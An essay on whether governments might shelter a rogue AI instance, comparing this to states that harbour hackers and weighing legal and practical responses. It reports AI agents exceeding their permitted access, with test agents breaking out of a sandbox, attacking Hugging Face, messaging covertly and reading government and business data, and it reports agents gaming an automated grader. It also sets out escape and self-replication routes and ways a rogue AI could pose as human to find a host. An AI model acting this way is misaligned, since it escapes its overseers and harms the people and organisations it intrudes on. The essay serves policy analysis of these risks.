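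Three months later, Air and colleagues tested several of the steps together by telling AI models to break into a test computer, copy a model's weights onto it and start a working copy there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. Qwen3.6-27B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in 33 percent. In one demonstration, Qwen's copies made further copies. The model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours, so shutting down every copy would have required action in four countries.

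The test was easy in important ways. Each target had one simple weakness and no other defences. Each also had the expensive chips needed to run the copy, which most web servers lack. The Claude models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. The researchers had also told the models to replicate, so the results measure ability and don't show whether a model would try it unprompted.

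Even so, the results make some cautious assessments look dated. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) rated loss of control only "weakly plausible", partly because much of the evidence came from artificial settings. That criticism also applies to Air and colleagues' work. But the review covered systems available up to mid-2025, and of the Claude models they tested, the newest one available by then succeeded 6 percent of the time.

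Meanwhile, the largest AI companies gave replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic first made replication a threshold for stricter safeguards and later dropped it. OpenAI reclassified it as a research topic, so it no longer holds up the release of a model.

Security researchers had begun to think of a rogue AI as a possible adversary. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argued in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, that traditional defence planning assumes human opponents. A powerful rogue AI would have different motives and might be impossible to deter or threaten. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people could release such a system on purpose, so it might not have to escape. Even if the AI could not be threatened, other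 countries could threaten a government that protected it, so it matters whether any government would do so.

### The argument that an AI system might seek a host

The March 2026 report dealt with AI agents that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision, about as well as a sophisticated criminal group. According to the report, such agents might become possible between 2028 and 2030 if recent trends continued. It described governments and criminals as likely to want them as tools, and discussed what might happen if the operators lost control of them.

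A rogue agent might not last. Its goals might drift, and its developer might regain control or use a built-in off switch. Even if such agents spread, according to the report, the authorities could keep their numbers down through constant pressure, much as police do with cybercriminals. The report listed a few developments that could upset this balance, including protection by a government.

The argument starts from the fact that AI systems run on chips in physical buildings, where local authorities can seize the chips or cut the power. An AI system could reduce this danger by finding a government or a corrupt official to protect the site. The host would provide territory and legal cover in return for money or technology. The report compares an AI system in this position to a contractor with ties to a state. In the terms used for hackers, this arrangement would be co-optation.

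The report says weak states would be the easiest hosts and cites Myanmar's scam centres as a precedent. A militia, a criminal group or a few corrupt officials could offer protection without the central government's involvement. The AI system might then weaken the local authorities further and become a "digital warlord" with a secure base.

A stronger government hostile to the countries trying to shut the system down could do more, such as supplying equipment, helping the system buy what it needed, and threatening military retaliation against anyone who attacked the site. In return it might want help with spying or technology. The report describes this as less likely, because the system could prove unreliable or turn on its host, and other countries might threaten the host. Pariah states are a possible exception, according to the report. North Korea, for example, already uses cybercrime to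 pay for weapons and might see a profit in working with an AI system.

The report calls these scenarios "highly speculative" and says a rogue system would have to meet at least three conditions to succeed:

- It would need very strong skills in manipulation, negotiation and diplomacy, well beyond what hacking requires. It would have to exploit the conflicting interests of many people, which governments themselves often fail to do.
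- It might have to pose as human or find human helpers, because officials would be extremely wary of dealing with an autonomous AI system. For example, it could pretend to be a criminal group looking for a remote place to keep its computers.
- It would have to withstand attempts to take it over or copy it. China, Russia and the United States would probably see a system this capable as a threat, and might try to seize control of it rather than bargain with it or leave it alone.

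The first condition seems too strict for the weakest hosts. A militia commander in Myanmar may not expect much diplomacy from a tenant who pays on time. An AI system with money and a few human helpers might be able to pay rent well before it could negotiate with a government.

If a rogue AI posed as a criminal gang, its host might not know what he was protecting. A commander who tolerates or sells protection to tenants he believes are ordinary criminals has made no decision about AI. Foreign governments would have to find out what was running on the machines and convince him of it before they could assume he knew enough to act. The Americans could assume this of the FSB once they had given it the hackers' names.

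The third condition may be the hardest to meet. A host can't copy a hacker's skills, but it might be able to copy the weights of a model running on its territory. A capable government would then have little reason to keep the bargain. A militia might lack the expertise to copy the weights, which is another reason to expect the hosts to be weak.

The Myanmar precedent is also limited because a site full of AI chips would probably need even more power and better connections than the compounds that Thailand cut off. The report relies on comparisons like this one because there are no cases of governments sheltering rogue AI to study.

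It also mentions a simpler possibility, that intelligence services that already work with criminals, as Russia's do, might help them run autonomous hacking agents, although the services would probably keep the best technology for themselves. People would still control these agents, at least at first, so Russia would be continuing its existing arrangement with more powerful tools.

### The incidents of 2026

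In July 2026 about 700 AI agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment it meant to keep sealed off. More than 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged over 70,000 messages, and many of the agents reached the internet. They got into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, no government or criminal gang directed the attack.

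OpenAI did not notice the attack until 19 July. Daily Sabah's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' hacking incidents* reports that Hugging Face had detected it first. The Indian Express reported that some of the agents' tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, so the agents looked for other ways to satisfy the test. In some transcripts they disguised their actions, but outside investigators found that they were trying to deceive an automated scoring program rather than people. The agents were running in OpenAI's test environment, so the company could intervene once it knew about the attack.

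In June an OpenAI agent doing research entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and accessed non-public files. UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the Australian authorities until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. An official investigation found that patients' confidential data was safe. The authorities took the portal offline and moved its contents to a more secure system. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations, including mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour and changes to criminal law.

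More cases emerged during the autumn. OpenAI said its agents had used at least ten more websites to communicate without permission, according to Modern Diplomacy's *OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Used 10+ Sites for Unauthorized Communications* (2026). The agents also targeted US government sites, as Greenbaum (2026) reported in *OpenAI Bots Go Rogue Again, This Time On US Government Sites*. Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* reports that Anthropic's Claude hacked the systems of four companies and Google's Gemini hacked those of three during cybersecurity experiments.

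On 15 October India's national cyber agency, CERT-In, warned that agents used by unnamed AI developers for research and testing had read business records at Indian organizations, including personal and confidential material. According to Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, the affected organizations found out only because the developers reviewed their own records and reported the intrusions.

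The next month California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company had knowingly tested dangerous technology without proper safeguards, and called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Several Democrats in Congress proposed bills to regulate AI, according to The New Republic's *California Sues AI Giant Over Rogue Bot Activity*.

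Australia, India and California therefore concentrated on the developers and better security, and had no host state to confront. Australia could get an explanation from a known company in an allied country, although it had to wait about three months. If the agent had been running on hidden servers in a hostile country, Australia might have had nobody to ask for an explanation.

The laboratories had allowed these copies of their models to run, but not to enter other people's systems. The agents were therefore not unauthorized AI instances in the sense relevant to sheltering. Their actions do show that agents can attack outside systems without being told to, and that the company running them may be slow to notice.

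Criminals also use AI agents on purpose. In September the security company GreyNoise described an AI-run campaign that had compromised at least 440 installations of a printing program at 395 organizations in 48 countries. Eurasia Review rightly separates this from the laboratory incidents, because people had directed the agents to attack.

### No known case of a government host

By December 2026 there was no public report of a government hosting an unauthorized AI instance. A related dispute between governments concerns distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. The United States has accused Chinese AI companies of using it for "malicious" copying on an industrial scale, according to iTnews' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*. If the accusation is true, the companies are running their own models that imitate American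 ones, not stolen copies of the American weights.

The lack of reports is only moderately reassuring. The Indian organizations did not notice the agents in their own systems, and a government would have good reasons to hide an AI system it was protecting. If the system had posed as a gang, even the government might not know it was protecting an AI. But a rogue AI would need a steady supply of computing power and money before it could offer a government much. Air and colleagues provided the machines and the weak targets for their tests, so their results give little evidence about whether a system could support itself for months.

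### Objections to the word "rogue"

Many critics think "rogue" was the wrong word for the incidents of 2026. In the Homeland Security Newswire article, a technology law scholar argues that only humans go rogue. Computer scientists have known for decades that software pursuing a fixed goal will try every option its makers have not ruled out. In this view, headlines about rogue agents wrongly suggest that the companies could have done little to prevent the attacks.

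Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Sayash Kapoor had doubted that more capable models would necessarily escape human control, but they partly changed their minds after the incidents. According to The Indian Express, they now accept that companies have applied basic controls less well than they expected, and that agents have become better at exploiting weak test environments. But they do not think humans are losing control of AI. The agents were still working on tasks people had given them, people could intervene, and there was little evidence that the agents had lasting goals of their own.

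Others worry more about who escapes blame. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, accuses AI companies of "responsibility laundering". She says they call their systems autonomous after a spectacular public failure, and mere tools when they can blame a user for everyday harm. The security expert Bruce Schneier compared an AI agent to a dog that bites someone. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, he said "It's your dog", and that the owner can't avoid blame by claiming it went rogue.

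These critics are largely right about the laboratory incidents. OpenAI chose to test agents' hacking skills, built the environment that failed to contain the agents, and did not monitor it closely enough. Calling them rogue adds little to that account and may make the company look less responsible than it was.

The word "rogue" is more useful for a copy that no person controls, whatever its goals, because even the developer can't switch it off. A company's carelessness could lead to this, and the company could still be liable for the damage.

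Officials who had ordered an AI system to attack another country could also falsely claim that it had gone rogue, much as Moscow can blame independent criminals for an attack that suits it. Other governments would then need evidence of who controlled the system, such as who paid for its chips and whether the officials had tried to turn it off.

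## What a government would gain and risk by sheltering an AI system

The benefits governments have gained from sheltering hackers are the best guide to why they might shelter an AI system. Some of those benefits would carry over. But a government can copy an AI system's weights and run them itself, which it can't do with a hacker's skills. If it leaves the original running, it either wants something its own copy couldn't provide or can't get rid of the original.

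### Money, services and bribes

Money is the simplest motive. North Korea's hackers steal for the state, and militias in Myanmar collect rent from scam compounds. An AI system might similarly earn money by stealing cryptocurrency, defrauding people online or doing remote programming jobs under false names. The host would profit only if the system earned more than its chips and electricity cost. The replication tests of 2026 don't settle whether it could. Collecting a share of the earnings would be easier, since whoever controls the building can cut the power if payments stop.

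North Korea would gain less from sheltering a rogue AI than its record of cybertheft suggests. It already employs skilled hackers who follow orders, and it could give them AI tools without having to trust a system that nobody controls. A militia commander in Myanmar's Karen State has no hackers of his own, but he knows how to rent out land and guards. A rogue AI that pays its rent on time may be worth more to him than AI tools he can't use.

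Russian intelligence officers wanted stolen documents from hackers such as Maksim Yakubets, as well as skills that the state couldn't easily hire. An AI model's skills are in its weights, so an agency that wanted those skills could run its own copy of the model and give it orders. A particular instance might still have things that a fresh copy lacked, such as stolen passwords or access to a foreign ministry's network. The agency could copy some of that too, but not files that the system kept on machines abroad. The agency would also have to decide whether to believe the system. An officer who suspects a hacker of lying can threaten him with prison, but has no equally simple threat to use on software.

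Of the reasons states tolerate cybercriminals, bribery applies most directly to AI systems, because an official can take a bribe even if the government has no interest in sheltering the system. Grigory Tsaregorodtsev, an FSB major in Perm, took money from card thieves for protection that had no obvious benefit to Moscow. An official who sold protection to an AI system would keep the money, while any sanctions that followed would hurt the whole country.

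The official would find it harder to hide an AI system than a hacker. A hacker can work from a flat if a few people look away, but a building full of AI chips would attract the attention of customs officers, the electricity company and perhaps rival officials who wanted a share. The major's clients informed on him when he failed to free them. An AI system would have no prison sentence to reduce by informing, but its payment records could expose an official just as well if investigators seized the machines.

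### Deniability, bargaining and defiance

After the attack on Colonial Pipeline, President Biden said he did not believe that the Russian government was involved. A government that sheltered a rogue AI could likewise say that it did not control the attacker, and this might be true. If the government ran a copy itself, it would be responsible for everything the copy did. Deniability is therefore one of the better reasons for a government to let the original operate independently instead of running a copy.

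The host government's deniability might not last long, though. Ransomware hackers rent servers in many countries, so an investigator who finds a server may still not know which country shelters them. If an AI system runs in one building, foreign governments can give the host the address, and after that the host can't claim ignorance. A government could also get much the same deniability more safely by running its own copy of an AI system and claiming that the copy had gone rogue.

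Daniel Byman, a political scientist who studies terrorism, calls a government a passive sponsor if it knowingly lets a terrorist group raise money, recruit or hide on its territory without directly helping it. Such governments often tolerate the group because it doesn't threaten them and they lose little by doing nothing. An AI instance that attacked only foreigners might survive for the same reasons, even if nobody in the government had any use for it. No ministry would want the job of removing it. The government would probably stop tolerating the AI once it stole from a domestic bank.

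Sheltering an AI system might also give a government leverage in negotiations. Russia's arrests of REvil members gave the United States something it wanted, and Russia has also recovered hackers through prisoner exchanges. The host of an AI system could offer to shut it down in return for relief from sanctions. But foreign governments would have trouble checking that the host had kept its side of the deal because, unlike a jailed hacker, the system could keep working elsewhere if a copy survived. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) argues that once other states know a model exists, they may be unable to verify that its owner has deleted every copy, even if the owner has done so. The argument concerns AI developers under a future international agreement, but a host would have the same problem.

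Foreign governments might therefore prefer to pay for something they could observe, such as a year without attacks. However, when the political scientist Navin Bapat modelled American military aid to governments that host terrorist groups, he found that the aid gives those governments a reason not to disarm the groups, because the aid depends on the groups' continued existence. A government paid every year to contain a rogue AI would have a similar reason never to eliminate it.

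A government may also refuse a rival's demand because giving in would make it look weak. Russia called the arrest of Roman Seleznev, whose father was a member of parliament, a kidnapping, and its constitution forbids it to extradite citizens. An AI system has no citizenship or family connections, and few Russians would feel humiliated if an American company's stolen software stopped running, though they might well object to American inspectors. Barnett points out that states may have AI chips in secret military data centres and refuse to let foreigners track them. A government that turned inspectors away to protect such a site could end up sheltering a rogue AI elsewhere in the country, even if it had no wish to keep it.

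### Why most governments would rather copy the weights

A government that finds an unauthorized AI instance on its territory can shut it down, leave it running, or copy the weights and run them under state control. It may be most tempted to combine these options by copying the weights, shutting down the original in front of foreign diplomats, and asking for something in return.

By sheltering an AI system, a country that could never have trained a leading model would get one almost free, because models are easy to copy and run. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, total around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but a single cluster of only a few can run it.

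A government would gain a limited advantage from obtaining a stolen model. If the model is six months ahead of the best one that anyone can download, the government gains a lead of about six months. The AI might also encrypt its weights, though it would be hard to keep them secret for long from whoever physically controlled the machines.

Leaving the instance alone could be the better choice if the state lacked the chips or the skill to use a copy. A few chips can run one copy of a model, but an intelligence agency that wanted to read millions of stolen emails would need many more, as well as engineers. According to the March 2026 report on autonomous hacking, Russia would struggle to use stolen models because so many specialists had left during the war. A militia would presumably find it even harder.

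A shortage of chips in the host country would limit the original AI system as well as a copy, so it favours sheltering the original over copying its weights only if the original has its own access to computers. Suppose the system already rents 500 chips in three countries through front companies and pays for them with stolen cryptocurrency. Copying the weights would not give the government any of this operation, but a deal with the system could give it a share.

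The government might also be unable to remove the system. Copies could be running on hacked computers all over the country, with new ones appearing as fast as the police found the old. The government would not have chosen to tolerate the system, but it might make a deal with it to limit the damage, and from abroad that deal would look much like shelter.

### Which countries have the chips

Russia has plenty of experience sheltering hackers but few modern AI chips. It makes no advanced chips, and its supercomputers use older Nvidia chips from before the war, according to Bryanski's *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia*. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cites estimates from Kodik, a Russian company, that the number of servers with AI chips reaching Russia through parallel imports (those made without the manufacturer's permission) fell from thousands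 in 2024 to tens in 2026. The usual delivery time rose from two months to six. One company's estimates may miss much of the smuggling, but Russia's largest bank has similar complaints.

That bank, Sberbank, develops the country's leading AI model, GigaChat. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*, the bank relies partly on a stockpile of Western chips and would like to buy Chinese ones. The most likely supplier, Huawei, already has large orders from Chinese companies, including one from ByteDance worth $5.6 billion. Sberbank's chief executive went to China in May 2026 to discuss the purchase, but a person who knew about the talks told Reuters they were inconclusive. Russia hopes to manufacture chips by 2030 with methods roughly 25 years behind the best.

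Russian data centres are also short of electricity. Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi* puts their total capacity at 1.8 gigawatts, compared with 30.9 in China and 50.4 in the United States. The Moscow region was due to add 199 megawatts in 2026 but is now expected to add 66.

A rogue AI running on computers in Russia would be using modern chips that Sberbank and the army badly want. An official who found several hundred of them in private hands would have a strong reason to confiscate them, whereas the Russian state has never had a comparable reason to seize a hacker's laptop. Russia therefore looks like a plausible host mainly for a system whose computers are in other countries.

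North Korea appears to have much less computing power. *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡* (羅, 2026) describes a South Korean institute's study of papers that North Korean researchers published between 2023 and 2026. The researchers used Nvidia's Tesla P100, the RTX 2070 gaming card, and a Qualcomm phone chip, all released between 2016 and 2018. The institute concluded that North Korea has laboratory-scale servers but not necessarily any large AI facility. The country may have more than the papers show, because researchers might not name the army's best equipment in an international journal.

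After the Binance theft, Pyongyang can afford better chips, but it has trouble getting them delivered. According to an earlier report by the same institute, described in 세계일보's *국가안보전략연구원 “北 연구자들 엔비디아 GPU 다수 활용...군사용 전용 가능성*, the chips probably arrive through Chinese brokers, shell companies in third countries and payments in cryptocurrency. That route may work for a few dozen cards, but filling a data centre this way would be much harder.

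But a government or an AI system can use chips without owning them. The United States forbids the export of Nvidia's best chips to China, yet a Chinese company can rent the same chips in Malaysia over the internet. An investor told AFP that American rules "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it" (*How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*, The Korea Times, 2026). A White House adviser said the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

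An AI system with money and a front company might rent chips in the same way. One country would host the computers, while another protected the system's bank accounts and human helpers. Russia has recently made such a split easier. Bryanski reports that a new decree lets Russian companies use data centres abroad with the security services' permission. The services should therefore know which companies do so, and could not easily claim ignorance if one of those companies turned out to be a front.

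Kazakhstan is a likely place for Russian companies to look for computing power. Freedom Holding, a large Kazakh bank, said in October that it was ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's latest B300 chips, which would be more than Kodik thinks Russia obtained through parallel imports all year. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev has invited Sberbank and the technology company Yandex to expand in his country. His government values its ties with the West and would have little reason to shelter a rogue AI knowingly, but it might not notice one among a data centre's customers.

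China has the chips, electricity and engineers to run almost any model it could copy. It also has strong AI companies, so a stolen American model would be less valuable to China than to Russia. If Beijing found a rogue AI, it would probably copy whatever was useful and shut the system down.

### A worked example

A government's choice can be written as a sum:

Value of leaving the instance running = gains − domestic harm − risk of losing control − (chance of detection × added penalty)

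To decide whether to shelter a rogue AI instance, a government can add up the gains, which include money, services, deniability and bargaining value, and subtract three things. The first is harm to its own people and companies. The second is the risk of losing control, measured as the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do. The third is whatever foreign governments would do to the host beyond what they are already doing. Shutting the instance down counts as zero, so the government would do better by keeping it if the result is positive. The same calculation works for a state-run copy, once the government also subtracts the cost of chips and staff.

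The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year. The two states are identical except that one is already under heavy sanctions and the other depends on foreign trade. Either state would gain $200 million from the instance's earnings and $100 million in other benefits by leaving the instance alone.

| | Sanctioned state leaves it running | Sanctioned state runs a copy | Trading state leaves it running | Trading state runs a copy |
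|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 300 | 120 | 300 | 120 |
| Domestic harm | −40 | −10 | −40 | −10 |
| Risk of losing control | −60 | −20 | −60 | −20 |
| Chance of detection | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Added penalty | 100 | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected penalty | −50 | −30 | −1,000 | −600 |
| **Result** | **150** | **60** | **−800** | **−510** |

The sanctioned state does best by leaving the instance running, while the trading state does best by shutting it down, solely because of the added penalty. With these numbers, leaving the instance running is better only if the penalty is below $400 million. For that to be true, the trading state would have to believe that foreign governments had less than a one in ten chance of finding out.

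The sanctioned state's best choice also depends on how much the instance earns. Without the $200 million, leaving it alone would cost the state $50 million a year, and running a copy would be the best choice. Copying would also be best if the state had more chips. If they raised the gains from a copy to $250 million, the state would net $190 million from copying, compared with $150 million from leaving the original alone. This suggests that selling chips to a sanctioned state could make it less likely to shelter a rogue AI, though the chips would also make the state better at using a stolen one.

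The most uncertain figure is the risk of losing control. The $60 million in the table could represent a 1 percent yearly chance of a $6 billion disaster. If the true chance were 5 percent, the state would lose $90 million a year by leaving the instance alone. If the risk from a state-run copy also rose fivefold, the state would lose $20 million by copying, and it should shut everything down. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between 1 and 5 percent, and a leader who badly needs money may choose the lower one.

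The table may also understate the penalty for the sanctioned state, because it assumes that foreign governments can only add more sanctions. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state, so other governments may threaten to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Their examples range from covert interference to physical attacks on data centres. They also say that countries share an interest in keeping AI chips away from terrorists and "small pariah states". However, their argument about sabotage mostly concerns projects by great powers, and a system that only stole cryptocurrency might not provoke such a drastic response. Barnett adds that leaders may be unwilling to commit to using force, which would make the threat less convincing.

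Data centres are easy to damage. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit Sberbank and Yandex sites that held roughly 11 percent of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Full repairs could take up to six months, and Yandex permanently lost about 3 percent of the affected cloud customers' data. But Ukraine and Russia were already at war, so the strikes are weak evidence of whether any country would start bombing another over a rogue AI.

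Foreign governments could also offer the sanctioned state a reward for shutting the instance down. Sanctions relief worth more than $150 million a year should persuade it, but the state could accept the offer and secretly keep a copy.

This calculation assumes that the government decides as a single actor. A corrupt official would instead weigh his bribe against his own possible prison sentence. The trading state would lose $800 million by keeping the instance, but an official there who took $2 million and expected to get away with it would still profit. Even the countries with the most to lose may therefore have to worry about corruption in their own police and ministries.

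### Where the comparison with hackers fails

The FSB controls hackers mainly by frightening them, and most have homes and families within its reach. An AI system has no family, and the host can't hold one copy hostage to control the others. Nobody knows whether losing a copy would matter to a system. The host has considerable power over a system that runs only on its territory, because it controls the machines, but very little over one with copies elsewhere.

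The rule against domestic targets might not carry over either. An AI system could run the same language check as some Russian malware, but the rule would protect the host only if every copy followed it, including copies abroad that no longer took instructions from the copy that made the promise. An agent might also break the rule by accident, such as by attacking a foreign software company whose customers included the host's own banks. A hacker who did that could apologize, pay someone off or go to prison as a warning to others. The host could delete the copy responsible, but that might not deter the others.

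Large AI systems are also harder to hide than hackers. A hacker needs a laptop and an internet connection, while hundreds or thousands of AI chips need a building with heavy cooling and a strong power supply. Barnett suggests that satellite images, studies of the power grid and supply records could help reveal chips a state had moved to secret sites. These methods would work poorly against a single copy of a system running on a few smuggled chips in an office. But a single copy could probably earn less money and do less work, so the systems most worth sheltering would also be the easiest to find.

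The benefits might not last as long, either. Yakubets has been useful to someone for almost two decades, and the Russian state never had to replace him. Unless it could improve itself, a stolen AI model could be out of date in a year or two, and its host would then be taking much the same risks for a shrinking benefit.

The likely hosts for a rogue AI also differ from those for cybercriminals. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argued that Iran and China could easily follow Russia's example in tolerating ransomware gangs, because both have many people with technical training and governments that might not mind attacks on the United States. A rogue AI would need chips, electricity and someone willing to house it without asking many questions, rather than a trained local workforce. It might find these in a country that has never had a serious problem with hackers.

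## What other governments could do about a host

A government under attack from a rogue AI in another country would first have to decide what it could lawfully demand of the host. The leading case arose in October 1946, when two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than 40 sailors died. Although nobody proved who had laid the mines, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949, because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The Court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

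The judgment fits a rogue AI well because a mine, too, can keep working when nobody directs it. The Court could decide the case without identifying who had laid the mines. It also accepted indirect evidence of what Albania knew, because a country can rarely collect direct proof on another's territory. But the Court ruled that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by later sweeping the mines without permission. So a host can be in the wrong without its victims gaining the right to enter its territory and remove the danger themselves.

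### Whether the duty applies to computers

In 2015 a UN group of government experts applied the idea to cyberspace, writing that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts with computers. The General Assembly endorsed this voluntary norm. In 2021 another expert group added that a government need not monitor everything on its networks. But it should take reasonable steps once it learns of a problem, so giving the host an address matters legally as well as practically.

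Governments disagree about whether they also have a binding duty, which lawyers call due diligence. France, Germany and the Netherlands say they do. The United States, Britain and Israel say there is too little state practice to establish such a rule for cyberspace. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, says governments must prevent cross-border harm when they use or regulate AI agents, but concedes that enforcement is weak.

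If the host's duty to act is binding, an injured country may take countermeasures, which are normally illegal steps such as disabling servers inside the host country. These must be proportionate and must not involve force. If the norm is only voluntary, the victim is mostly limited to steps that were already lawful, such as expelling diplomats. As a leading victim of ransomware, the United States would seem to gain from a binding rule, but a strict duty might cause problems for it before it did for Russia, because American laboratories were behind most of the known AI incidents of 2026.

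### When no person directs the system

Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a private actor's conduct counts as the state's if the actor follows the state's instructions or works under its direction or control. In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that the state must have effective control of the particular operations, and that supplying money and weapons is not enough. A state is also responsible if it later adopts the conduct as its own, as Iran did when it endorsed the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran.

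A host that supplies a rogue AI with electricity can switch it off but may be unable to steer it. That power is probably not effective control, so the host would be responsible for failing to act rather than for the attacks. If the host's intelligence officers gave the AI targets and the AI acted on them, the attacks might count as the state's. But the 2001 rules were written for people, and it is unsettled how they apply to software that nobody directs.

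*When AI Agents Attack*, a Carnegie Europe paper (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), finds that existing rules assume people control cyber operations and investigators can trace those people's intentions to a state. States remain responsible for the systems they deploy, but if an AI chooses its own targets or goes beyond its orders, other governments will find it much harder to prove who is responsible.

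Extradition helps even less. The UN cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, lets a country refuse to hand over its own citizens, though it must then refer the case to its prosecutors if the other country asks. Extradition and domestic prosecution both require a human suspect. The convention's offences also require intent, so a break-in by a system that nobody directs might not be a crime under it. Prosecutors could still pursue a landlord or an official who knowingly helped. The convention's rules on preserving data and searching computers may be more useful, but they also depend on the host's cooperation.

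### From a warning to force

The mildest step is to tell the host what is running on its territory and where. A militia commander who thinks his tenants are ordinary criminals may not believe it, so investigators could collect evidence with decoy computers containing hidden instructions that only an AI system would follow. But Milan Patel of the FBI complained that American tips had helped the FSB find talent, and a tip about an AI could be worse, because the host could use the address to find the weights and copy them. Investigators might do better to withhold the location until the host agrees to let foreign technicians attend the shutdown.

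A request to shut the system down can work only if the host controls the building and has some reason to agree. Russia's raids on REvil show that a capable host can act on such a request when it hopes to gain something. Foreign governments should also ask the host to preserve payment records and network logs, which could reveal where other copies are running and would be destroyed if the host hastily wiped the machines. They could then watch whether the attacks stopped, though the attacks would also stop if the host had moved a copy to a military site and kept it offline.

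Sanctions only work against a person or company with something to lose. A rogue AI has no bank account in its own name, but the firm that houses it buys equipment abroad, and its front companies need payment services. Csernatoni and Pawlak call such services choke points, and say governments need to settle what legal authority they have to cut off hostile actors. The Russian hosting firm Aeza responded to sanctions by moving some of its servers rather than closing. A firm with hundreds of AI chips would find moving harder. The officials who protect the firm may be harder to hurt with sanctions if everything they own is at home.

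Chip controls work slowly and mostly affect AI systems that need more chips to grow. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat AI chips like enriched uranium, with records of every shipment. Barnett proposes that new chips should work only if their location can be verified, and that small buyers should rent computing power from large data centres rather than own chips. Renting would make customers easier to monitor if the data centres checked their identity with more than a credit card. But North Korea still gets some chips after years of sanctions, and a few are enough to run one copy of a model.

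Governments have more power over a model that its developer still runs. In mid-2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to two of its models. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, the order in effect disabled the models for every customer. Such an order could not cut off access to a stolen copy running on someone else's machines.

Other governments would need help from the companies that carry the host's traffic to cut the site's network links. This works best against a small country with few connections. When Thailand cut off the scam compounds across its border, the gangs allegedly turned to satellite internet, and an AI system could do the same. Copies in other countries would also keep running. But a copy without a connection can't steal or trade, so it would soon stop paying rent, and that might be enough to persuade a militia commander to stop sheltering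 it.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) ranks the possible responses by severity. The mildest isolate particular systems. The next level includes shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power, and the most severe includes cutting off electricity. The paper warns that containing a hostile system is not enough, because it may have left dormant copies that start again once the restrictions end. If the system has spread abroad, governments will have to either coordinate or violate other countries' sovereignty. The paper leaves aside the geopolitics of that choice, which is the main problem when a government is sheltering the AI.

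Sabotage means entering the host's computers or damaging its equipment without permission. In 2021, hackers working for several governments forced REvil offline this way, though its members in Russia remained free for a time. Sabotaging an AI system would require reaching every copy at about the same time.

Private companies could attempt such operations under one US memo. According to Just Security, they may target foreign cybercrime groups that are neither part of a foreign government nor wholly under its direction. Companies may assume a group qualifies unless American intelligence agencies can show a connection to a government. Criminals running a stolen model in a host country that merely tolerates them would usually qualify. A rogue AI might not, since it is unclear whether software that nobody directs counts as a "group". The memo forbids operations likely to kill people or amount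 to a use of force, but a company could still break something that a nuclear-armed host cares about.

Military force has the narrowest legal basis. The UN Charter allows it only in self-defence or with the approval of the Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes, and a system that only stole money would hardly justify it. Lawyers also disagree about whether the laws of war protect data as an "object", according to the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law*. If they don't, an army at war would face fewer legal limits on deleting a model's weights than on bombing a data centre that civilians also use.

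### Proposals for extreme cases

*Superintelligence Strategy* would rely on a standing threat to sabotage any state's bid to build a dominant AI. The responses would escalate from spying and covert tampering, such as corrupting the training data, to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then physical strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary.

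The threat works better against a large training project than against a sheltered AI, because rivals can find a huge data centre, while a rogue AI might run on rented chips in several countries. Hendrycks and colleagues also consider small pariah states too unpredictable to be restrained by deterrence alone, so the threat is weakest against some of the most likely hosts.

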